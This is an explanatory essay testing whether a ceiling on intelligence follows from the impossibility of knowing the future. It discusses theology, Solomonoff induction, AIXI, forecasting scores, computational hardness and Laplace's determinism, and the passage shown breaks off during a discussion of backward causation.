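# Would unbounded intelligence require impossible knowledge of the future?

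## The argument and its premises

Philosophers of mind and AI researchers have long asked whether intelligence has a ceiling, a level that no biological or artificial mind could pass. Most proposed ceilings come from physics or the theory of computation: signals travel no faster than light, computers need energy, and some problems have no general method of solution. A different argument is based on knowledge of the future. According to this argument, a mind without limits would know everything, including what happens tomorrow, but information about tomorrow's events cannot travel back to today, so no mind is without limits.

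Some people go on to infer that superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, could never exist, or could do little harm if it did.

With its premises numbered, the argument runs as follows.

(1) If intelligence has no upper limit, then for every question some level of intelligence answers it correctly.

(2) Some questions concern future events that nothing available now settles.

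(3) Answering them would take information that only the future event carries.

(4) Causality forbids information to pass from later to earlier.

(5) So intelligence has an upper limit.

The further conclusion is:

(6) So superintelligence is impossible, or at least harmless.

The six lines reconstruct an argument that circulates informally, and no single author is responsible for all of them. The first five are valid if "answers it correctly" in premise (1) means "answers it reliably", since a lucky guess can answer any yes-or-no question correctly. On that reading, premises (2) to (4) supply a question that no mind can reliably answer, and (5) follows. Line (6) does not follow, because it makes a comparison with humans and the first five lines never mention them.

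### The causality step in print

The clearest published statements of the causality step concern God. In *Causation, Time, and God's Omniscience*, Swinburne (2017) claims that a cause must last through a period when its effect is not happening, as well as through the whole period when it is. On this account, therefore, nothing causes an earlier or simultaneous event. Swinburne adds that a belief held at a given time belongs wholly to that time. So a God who exists in time cannot infallibly know today what people will freely do tomorrow. Swinburne therefore defines omniscience to exclude knowledge of future free actions.

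Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of religion, points out that the usual argument that infallible foreknowledge is incompatible with free will uses no other attribute of God, so it applies to any being with such foreknowledge. That would include a machine, but only if its beliefs about free choices could not possibly be false, which forecasting elections well does not require.

Padgett (2002), in *Divine Foreknowledge and the Arrow of Time*, defends something close to premise (4) on conceptual grounds. If only the present is real, a future event does not yet exist and cannot affect anything. If all times are equally real, and the direction of time is the direction from causes to effects, then an effect that precedes its cause is a contradiction. Padgett also considers a hard case, a rotating universe that the logician Kurt Gödel derived from Einstein's equations. A traveller there can move forward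 by a local clock the whole way and still arrive at an earlier point. Padgett replies that "before" and "after" are arbitrary labels in such a loop, so the loop contains no backward causation. Padgett may be right about the labels, but a forecaster in Gödel's universe could still bring home tomorrow's newspaper. Premise (4) has to rule out that possibility, which requires an argument from physics.

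If messages to the past are impossible, relativity implies that signals faster than light are impossible too. *Tachyons, Time Travel, and Divine Omniscience* describes a thought experiment with tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. An observer sends an infinitely fast burst of tachyons to a second observer who is moving away, and the burst triggers an equally fast reply. The equations of relativity imply that the reply arrives before the first burst leaves.

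Anselmi (2026), in *On Causality and Predictivity*, argues that fundamental physics should drop the notion of causality, but still holds that nobody can predict the future with certainty. Anselmi would reject premise (4) but still accept the ignorance of the future that it is supposed to explain, so that ignorance may not depend on causality.

Essays about machines tend to argue for a limit on intelligence on other grounds. Laforte's *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible* reaches the first half of (6) without mentioning causality. Laforte takes superintelligence to mean a system that produces accurate knowledge without experiments, by simulating every possibility and always picking the right one. In the essay's example, engineers developing a new material calculate and simulate, but then have to test, because real materials have properties that the calculations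 left out. A system that could skip the test would need a perfect simulation of the world, which would require infinite computing power, and nobody can have that. With finite power, the system becomes what Laforte calls "supercharged general intelligence", comparable to millions of the smartest people in a field working day and night.

Laforte expects supercharged general intelligence soon and thinks it could disrupt almost every part of life. Most of the essay's negative conclusion therefore comes from how it defines superintelligence. The survey paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes a better-known definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field that matters. Laforte's millions of tireless experts probably meet that definition.

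### Two meanings of "unbounded"

Premise (1) passes from "no upper limit" to "an answer for every question". Whether the step works depends on what "no upper limit" means.

"Unbounded intelligence" may mean that for every level of intelligence a higher one exists. In the series 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, each number is larger than the one before, but none reaches 1. If these are success rates at some task, each performer is better than the last, but none is perfect. The limit can also be lower than perfection. If we halve every number, the series still rises for ever but never reaches 1/2. Intelligence could be unbounded in this sense even if some questions could not be answered at any level, so premise (1) is false on this reading.

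"No upper limit" may also mean that intelligence could be actually infinite. But an infinite intelligence would not necessarily know everything, just as the infinite set of even numbers does not include 3. A mind could prove infinitely many theorems and still not know when a particular atom will decay, if nothing in the present determines it. ReKnew's podcast episode *If God Has 'Infinite Intelligence,' Wouldn't He Also Necessarily Have Exhaustive Foreknowledge* (2017) discusses the theological version of the inference from infinite intelligence to complete knowledge of the future.

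A defender can make premise (1) true by defining an infinitely intelligent mind as one that knows every truth. But (5) then rules out only a mind that knows everything, and leaves open whether minds could keep improving without end.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, speculating in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*), compares asking whether intelligence has an upper bound to asking whether strength does. He suggests that there are arbitrarily smart ways of turning inputs into outputs, but that for any fixed amount of computing there is a smartest one. The limit on one machine would then not limit intelligence in general, since someone can build a larger machine.

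### Omniscience and the best use of information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* entry includes a definition on which a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition and believes no false one. Philosophers disagree about which propositions "every" should cover, and the entry counts those about the future among the contested cases. Swinburne's narrower definition is one position in that dispute.

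Perfect reasoning is an ideal that is easy to confuse with omniscience. A perfect reasoner draws every conclusion the available information implies and believes nothing more strongly than that information warrants, but it can still be wrong about tomorrow. The two ideals coincide only where the available information settles everything. *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* (Paquette, 2020) illustrates this with a "book of knowledge" that someone in a closed room consults to answer questions slipped under the door. If the universe contains no uncertainty and the book is omniscient, it predicts the future perfectly and already contains the questions. In an uncertain universe, someone asked "What is the weather outside?" has to rely on past experience, ask for more information, or admit to not knowing.

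Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of all available information. Premise (2) amounts to the claim that some future events have irreducible uncertainty.

People know a good deal about the future, which complicates the argument. The encyclopedia's entry *Foreknowledge and Free Will* gives the example of someone who believes on strong evidence that university classes will begin on a certain date, and they do. That person knew in advance, although events could have proved the belief wrong. They inferred it from evidence available at the time, in the calendar and the habits of universities. Astronomers predict eclipses in the same way. Causality forbids receiving a message from a later event but still allows people to infer that event from earlier ones. The argument therefore needs premise (2) to establish that some events can't be inferred, so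 that premise (4) can rule out the remaining way of knowing about them.

Padgett distinguishes logical relations from causal influence. A sentence about the future may be true today because of what happens later, but this relation between the sentence and the event is logical, and no influence travels backwards in time. A question about next year can have a true answer now even if nothing in the present indicates what it is.

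Even a good reasoner can also lack information about the past and present. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss what econometricians call identification problems, which do not diminish as a sample grows. When a patient receives treatment B, nobody can observe what treatment A would have done for that patient. Recent election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2 percent, and a larger poll with the same response rate does not reveal what the people who did not respond think. Learning more requires either a different kind of data or an assumption about those people, and the stronger the assumption, the less credible the conclusion. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI systems built on today's dominant methods will do better than humans at such problems.

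### How forecasts are scored

Forecasters measure this gap with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Suppose that an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone could find out beforehand. A forecaster who states the probability *q* can expect a score of

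0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

which works out to

0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

The second term is zero when the forecaster says exactly 70%, and the expected score is then 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. Saying 50% also gives 0.25, so being overconfident by twenty points worsens the expected score here as much as having no opinion.

The two terms separate the two kinds of ignorance. Better reasoning can shrink (*q* − 0.7)², which measures how badly the forecaster has used the evidence. The 0.21 is irreducible uncertainty, and without new information, more intelligence can't bring the average score below it. A single forecast can do better by luck. Someone who says 100% gets a perfect score of 0 seven times in ten and the worst possible score, 1, the other three.

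New information lowers the floor. For example, a new instrument might read "high" two times in three, with the event having a 90% chance after a high reading and a 30% chance after a low one. The overall chance is still 70%, but a forecaster who reads the instrument can expect a score of 0.13 without being any more intelligent than before.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified the unusually accurate "superforecasters", says in the Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that good forecasting depends on calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means telling likely events from unlikely ones instead of giving every event the long-run average probability. In the example, the instrument improves resolution.

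Outside such examples, nobody tells the forecaster that the probability is 0.7. An election happens once, and the evidence on it includes facts that no one has noticed or thought to combine. A steady score of 0.21 is not enough to show whether a forecaster has reached the lowest achievable score or is missing a pattern that a better mind would find in the same data.

### From a limit to "impossible" or "harmless"

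Line (6) does not follow from a ceiling on all possible minds alone, because such a ceiling rules out a mind far above the human level only if humans are already close to it. Similarly, no sprinter will ever run 100 metres in zero seconds, but we can't infer from that limit whether someone will beat the current record.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, supply this missing premise for particular tasks in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They suggest that much of the error in forecasting and persuasion is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This is the right kind of premise for (6), but it is an empirical claim about how much room is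 left above human performance, and no principle about causes and effects can establish it.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways in which headroom, the room to improve on human performance, can be small. A task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence does it badly. They give examples of low ceilings on performance but expect ample headroom in many tasks, so a limit on one task does not imply a limit on the others.

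*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 conference paper, argues for something much nearer to (6). It treats prediction and planning as the main purpose of cognition and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only minimally more capable than people, if at all. Its reasons are chaos and the explosive growth in the number of possible futures, not causality. To illustrate the second reason, the paper describes a test of the chess program Stockfish on 100 half-played games. Once the program was searching about half a million positions, each further doubling of the search changed its chosen move only about 5% of the time.

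The test does not show that chess play was near its ceiling. It used Stockfish's own deepest search as the standard, so the levelling-off shows only that the results of shallower searches approached those of the deepest one. According to the same paper, AlphaZero, a neural-network program, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. The paper also grants that small advantages can matter a lot. A player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games, and a trading program that can predict five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market.

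The argument can conclude that AI is harmless only if it also assumes that a dangerous mind would have to be close to omniscient. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, comes close to saying this. Heylighen observes that no system, however intelligent, can predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has reliable minute-to-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances. Heylighen infers that computing power alone is unlikely to confer the "near-omniscient power" found in scenarios of human extinction. The observation about crime is sound, but it gives weaker support for the conclusion that AI is safe. People have conquered continents and wiped out species while knowing very little about the future, because they had an advantage over whoever stood in their way. Heylighen's other reasons for doubting those scenarios, which mostly concern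 the goals of AI systems, do not depend on this one.

Other writers accept firm limits on intelligence but still expect very capable machines. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, calls omniscience "out of the question" and lists obstacles from logic, computation and physics. Raye also thinks that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce knowledge that people can hardly imagine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts theoretical limits on superintelligence, but warns that they may matter little in practice, since approximate methods perform very well on many tasks with a fraction of the resources.

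### Which case tests which premise

Eight cases put pressure on different lines of the argument.

- The best possible learner in theory tests premise (1): can a mind be unsurpassable and still get answers wrong?
- Laplace's intellect, which calculates the whole future from the present, tests premise (2), because for such an intellect the present settles everything.
- An observer who sees only the past light cone, the region of space and time from which light or anything slower could have arrived, also tests premise (2). The question is whether facts that settle the future are available to anyone inside the world. Premise (4) enters here in its relativistic form.
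- A machine that does the opposite of what is predicted tests premise (3), since the forecaster may lack no information at all and still fail.
- A theorem about every possible knower tests premise (1) again, this time by logic, without any appeal to causality.
- Weather tests premises (2) and (3) in a system where present information runs out gradually, and where better measurements buy some extra days.
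- Forecasting contests between people and machines test the premise missing from (6), that humans are already near the limit.
- The psychologist Steven Pinker's charge that people picture superintelligence as omniscience tests the rest of (6), with Einstein at a thousand times the speed as the example of a mind that is limited and still far beyond any human.

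## The best possible learner in theory

According to premise (1), an intelligence without an upper limit could answer every question. One way to test this is to describe a learner with unlimited time and computing power and see which questions it still gets wrong. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, described such a learner in papers from 1964 and 1978.

### Solomonoff induction

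Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of data will continue. The data can be anything a computer can store as 0s and 1s, such as temperature readings or video. The procedure has four steps.

1. Consider every computer program that could have produced the data.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
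4. Predict with the rest. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only three programs fit the data so far, 0101. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next, one is 12 bits long and prints 1, and one is 13 bits long and prints 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the learner gives a 0 a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. If a 0 arrives, the learner discards the 12-bit program.

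*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces the method to two old principles: Ockham's razor, which favours simple explanations, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives an example from intelligence tests. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then 58 for *k* = 5. Solomonoff's learner keeps both rules and gives the shorter one much more weight.

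Some programs compute probabilities instead of printing definite bits. Each observation multiplies such a program's weight by the probability the program gave to what happened, so the data rarely rule it out completely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accordingly treats the method as ordinary Bayesian reasoning that includes every computable hypothesis.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions quickly become accurate if some program can compute the true probabilities. If we square the difference between the learner's probability and the true one at each step and add up the squares over an endless sequence, the expected total is finite. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives an upper bound on this total of roughly 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 100-bit program the bound is about 69, so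 on average the learner's probability will be off by ten percentage points or more at most about 6,900 times, however long the sequence.

The squares in this total are the part of the Brier score that better reasoning can shrink, such as (*q* − 0.7)² in the 70% example. The theorem does not limit the other part, irreducible uncertainty, which can keep growing forever.

### The fair coin

Losses can be counted in bits. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 0 bits for 100%, 1 bit for 50%, and 2 bits for 25%. Someone who gives each side of a fair coin 50% therefore loses 1 bit on every flip.

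A forecaster who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance every time and loses one bit per toss. Solomonoff's learner starts without that knowledge, but a short program describes a fair coin. If that program is 20 bits long, the learner gives any run of heads and tails at least 2^(−20) times the probability that the forecaster gives it, because the fair-coin program alone contributes that much. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the forecaster's by at most 20 bits. After a million tosses, the forecaster has lost 1,000,000 bits and the learner at most 1,000,020.

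So the learner soon settles near 50% and from then on loses one bit per toss. Its guesses of heads or tails are wrong about half the time, as are those of a predictor that knows the coin is fair. According to *The New AI*, Hutter proved that Solomonoff prediction makes essentially no more errors than any other predictor, including one that knows the true probabilities.

Some of the learner's programs have particular sequences of heads and tails written into them, and a few of these will match the next thousand tosses exactly. They don't help the learner predict the tosses, because it can't tell which of them are right until the coin lands. Specifying a thousand tosses takes about a thousand bits, so each of these programs starts with a tiny weight, and for each one that continues with heads there is a similar one that continues with tails.

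Unlimited computing therefore does not make chance events predictable, and premise (1) fails if "no upper limit" means no limit on reasoning. This assumes an ideal coin, where nothing in the data bears on the next toss. A real coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who measured its spin in mid-air might predict the result well, but only by using extra data.

### Knowing what follows and knowing what is so

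Some sequences look as random as coin tosses but are completely predictable. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random "seed" into a long string in which no efficient algorithm can find any regularity. Nobody had proved at the time that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on the belief that some candidates work. Solomonoff's learner would learn to predict the output of any of them, because the generator and its seed together make a short program. Once the learner has lost about as many bits as that program is long, it predicts the rest of the string almost perfectly.

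The learner succeeds with the pseudorandom string because the continuation follows from the data and a simple rule. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Aaronson observes that no human comes close to this. Someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, or the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The computing pioneer Alan Turing attributed the opinion that machines can never surprise us to the mistaken assumption that a mind learns all of a fact's consequences as soon as it learns the fact.

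Two questions with the same content can differ in difficulty. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a fast method for answering a whole family of questions, and that someone can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. He does not think this fully explains how people learn new things by thinking alone.

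Logical omniscience would far surpass human thought, but like the perfect reasoning discussed earlier, it would not amount to knowing all facts, as premise (1) requires. A logically omniscient mind still could not name the contents of a sealed envelope if nothing in its data implied them.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Solomonoff's learner only predicts. Hutter combined it with a rule for choosing actions and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its history, giving simpler ones more weight. For each action, it then considers every possible future, how likely that future is, and how much reward it would bring. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

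AIXI is the top scorer on a scale of intelligence that Legg and Hutter devised. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far into the next action (or into probabilities for the next action).
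- μ is an environment, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so 2^(−K(μ)) is the familiar weight that favours simplicity.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.

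The score can't exceed 1. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10). The definition uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so a single run of tosses can't produce two different programs. The chances of producing each program therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. Each V is at most 1, so multiplying the weights by the Vs can't raise their sum.

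Legg and Hutter capped the rewards because the usual alternative, discounting later rewards, makes an agent short-sighted. If a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay, a reward of 0.7 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.004, and the agent hardly plans beyond 20 steps.

The scale gives sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that plays only chess, scores very low because chess is one environment among infinitely many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in which situations scores higher because it does a little better than chance in almost every environment.

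Even AIXI scores less than 1, partly because E includes games of chance. In a game from *Universal Intelligence*, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The best guess is always "one", which is right half the time. If the reward for a correct guess is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, the possible rewards total 1. AIXI can expect about 1/2 at most, while a player who could see the future would get 1. The scale excludes such a player because an agent's only input is the history so far. Legg and Hutter thus built premise (4), the ban on information from the future, into their definition of an agent, and still got a scale that runs from random behaviour to a perfect reasoner.

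Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because the player had no evidence for saying "No".

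No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires determining which shorter candidates will eventually print the right output. Some programs run forever, and no general method identifies them all. Even with that information, calculating the expected rewards would be far too slow to be practical.

### Does the scale have a top?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether intelligence is bounded, starting with small worlds. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, a player who never loses is as intelligent as anything can be. Chess also has a limit, because a player who searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. That search is far too long for any real computer, so programs can get closer to perfect play but not reach it. Hutter remarks that minds at such a limit can differ only in speed and in the information available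 to them.

Chess and the coin-guessing game each have a best possible player, and neither player needs to know the future. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so its best possible player plays perfectly. The best possible player of the coin-guessing game is right half the time on average.

The progress of chess programs can also look bounded or unbounded depending on the scale. If perfect play has an intelligence of 1, successive programs might reach 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the same programs reach 10, 100 and 1,000, and scores can grow without limit. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but adds that a tiny lead on it might be decisive when highly capable agents compete, just as fractions of a second decide races.

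For the real world, Hutter uses the Legg–Hutter measure, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. Real machines can approach that score but never equal it. Their intelligence is therefore unbounded in the sense that any level they reach can be exceeded, although every level is below AIXI's. Line (5), the claim that intelligence has an upper limit, is true on this scale, but only because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards and the weights.

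People could be far below the ceiling or close to it, and Hutter leaves the question open. If humans score very low, they might experience the arrival of advanced machines as an explosion of intelligence even though the scale has a top. If they score near the top, machines with enormous computing power would be cleverer than people but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter writes of the idea that people already achieve their goals almost optimally, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out." He sees no good argument that humans are near even the limit of what biology allows. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans are more intelligent than dogs, and he thinks it plausible that the series continues.

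In *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, Christiano argues that any fixed amount of computing has a smartest program. There are only finitely many ways to choose, say, 10^40 operations, so one of them must be the best by whatever standard we pick. He also thinks an optimal way of acting exists even with no limit on computing, but that nothing physical could achieve it. Finding it would probably involve simulating every universe the agent might be in.

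### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, but the effect on K is limited. Someone can always write a translator from one language to another, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. For pure prediction, Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of language, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

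Rankings of agents depend more on the choice of language. We could design a language in which a single 1 describes chess and every other program must begin with a thousand 0s. Chess would then have almost all the weight, and Deep Blue would rank among the most intelligent agents. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AIXI is guaranteed the maximum score if it uses the same language as the measure. Legg and Hutter recommend using only very simple languages and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but in 2007 they conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

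An agent that acts can also fail to recover from a bad starting point. Suppose AIXI's language gives most of the weight to worlds where any departure from a fixed routine permanently ends all reward. AIXI will then never depart from the routine, so it will never collect the data that would correct this weighting. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the dependence on language "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI".

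Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, quotes that verdict and attributes the problem to treating a mind as software separate from the machine that runs it. Bennett instead treats the mind as part of its environment and equates intelligence with the ability to generalise from few examples. A policy here is a rule that restricts which outputs are acceptable. Among the policies that fit all the examples, the best learner chooses the "weakest", the one compatible with the most further cases, whereas Solomonoff's learner would favour the shortest. How weak a correct policy can be depends on the "vocabulary", the set of distinctions the physical system can make. Bennett's upper bound is the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary that best allows for weak policies.

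Bennett also calls this bound unattainable, because real systems have finite vocabularies, and infers that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. The bound assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that any other would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But a learner facing a different mix of tasks might do better with a different rule.

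The dispute is about which agent is best, and it doesn't change the result for the fair coin. In any of these languages, some finite program describes a fair coin, so Solomonoff's learner settles near 50% and loses one bit per toss. Bennett similarly says that intelligence doesn't help someone looking for meaning in random noise.

### Problems that are hard to compute

Some writers expect limited time to confine real minds. Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that hard problems surround any possible mind "on all sides". Its examples include finding the shortest route through a list of cities and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. These belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and are NP-complete, so a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The essay also claims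 that nothing in mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence", but this overlooks the Legg–Hutter measure.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. A proof would settle whether P, the class of problems with fast solutions, differs from NP, which is still an open question. The essay acknowledges this but relies on the fact that experts agree that P and NP differ. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that lists the reasons for this belief: many people have looked for a fast method and failed, finding one would make every problem in NP easy, and the writer simply thinks that P and NP differ.

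A stronger assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from clauses of three variables can be true, and held that every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) time for *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. In 2016, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* that researchers were unlikely to disprove a still stronger version any time soon. OpenAI then published an AI-generated refutation of both versions. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method replaces the exponent *cn* with one of order *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*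 (2026) gives a second refutation, which a Claude model discovered.

The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The method also offers nothing new for finding the route through the cities. But AI systems found that a mathematical limit experts had relied on for decades does not exist. Fortnow still believes that P versus NP needs ideas that AI won't produce on its own, though he writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), "I've given up predicting what AI will prove next".

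Some problems are provably hard. Aaronson cites chess on an *n* × *n* board, where the time needed for perfect play must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Such proofs apply to every computer, but they concern perfect answers to all cases of a problem as it grows. A program can beat every human at ordinary chess without playing perfectly. When a problem is only assumed to be hard, the limit is weaker, because a better algorithm may remove it. No algorithm can make up for missing information, so even with unlimited computing, Solomonoff's learner does no better on a fair coin than a person who says 50%.

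## An intellect that calculates the future

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that, unlike Solomonoff's learner, has all the data. In his 1814 essay, published in English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), this intellect knows all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything that exists at a single instant. (A calculation in Newton's mechanics also needs speeds and directions of motion.) The intellect is also "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis", so it can use one formula to calculate the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and can see the future as plainly as the past.

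Such a mind could answer every question about the future from information available now. Premise (2), that some of these questions can't be answered from information available now, would therefore be false. Premise (3), that answering those questions takes information from the future, would not apply to any question.

Laplace, unlike Swinburne, makes no exception for free choices. He holds that even the freest will cannot act without a motive, so human choices follow from earlier events like everything else.

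Laplace introduced the intellect to explain what probability is. He writes that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference is our ignorance. In his example, one of three urns, A, B and C, contains only black balls and the other two contain only white, but we don't know which is which. The chance of drawing a black ball from C is one third. It rises to one half if we learn that A contains white balls, and to certainty if we learn that B does too. The balls in C stay the same colour throughout. The best forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.22 with all the urns closed, 0.17 after looking into A, and 0 after looking into both A and B. If all uncertainty is of this kind, a mind with all the data would have no uncertainty.

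Laplace thought that astronomy gave a "feeble idea" of this intellect and that science was moving towards it, but that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

### Determinism and predictability

Laplace's intellect can succeed only if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) describes determinism roughly as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Some philosophers have tied determinism to prediction, including Karl Popper, who defined it in terms of predictability in 1982, according to the encyclopedia.

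A world is deterministic if its present fixes its future, and predictable if someone inside it could work out that future in time. A deterministic world can still be unpredictable because nobody can collect all the data, because small measurement errors grow, or because announcing a forecast changes what happens. Laplace avoids the first two problems by giving his intellect complete and exact data.

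### The eclipse forecast

Astronomers already predict eclipses the way Laplace's intellect would predict everything. They measure the moon's position and motion, apply the law of gravity, and calculate eclipses years in advance.

The moon's motion today has two effects. It determines what the astronomer measures through the telescope, which leads to the forecast, and it carries the moon between the earth and the sun years later. The forecast and the eclipse therefore share an earlier cause, and the eclipse does nothing to produce the forecast. Similarly, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings the storm, so the needle can warn of the storm without being influenced by it.

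If a passing star knocked the moon off course after the astronomer published the forecast, the eclipse would not happen, but the forecast would stay the same. It depended on the moon's earlier motion, not on the eclipse. Garrett (2023) considers a different case, in which a train wreck causes a psychic to know of it beforehand. If that were possible, preventing the wreck would remove the cause of the psychic's knowledge.

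Laplace's example is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path, and expected it to pass closest to the sun around the start of April 1759. Laplace counts this as a success, although the comet passed a few weeks early, in mid-March. Clairaut's forecast was more precise than Halley's because he took more causes into account, and neither man needed any information from 1759.

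If determinism is true, a mind with all the data and enough computing power could calculate every future event without receiving any information from the future. Complete foreknowledge would therefore be compatible with causes always preceding their effects, though relativity may prevent any mind from collecting all the data.

### Causes that come after their effects

Garrett's psychic would be a case of backward causation, in which a cause comes later than its effect. The philosopher David Hume ruled this out by defining a cause as the earlier of two events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), philosophers gave the idea little attention until Michael Dummett and Antony Flew debated it in the mid-1950s. Most of its defenders claim that a later event might help make the past what it was, just as present actions help make the future what it will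 be. They don't claim that anyone could change the past.

The best-known objection is the "bilking argument". Max Black published it in 1956, and Flew named it ("to bilk" means to cheat). *Max Black and Backwards Causation* (Garrett, 2022) quotes Black's example. Houdini announces "heads" or "tails" a minute before someone tosses a coin, and he is always right. Black supposes that the announcement does not influence the toss, that no earlier event causes the announcement, and that the two have no common cause. These conditions rule out everything that makes an eclipse forecast possible. The only remaining candidate for the announcement's cause is the toss itself.

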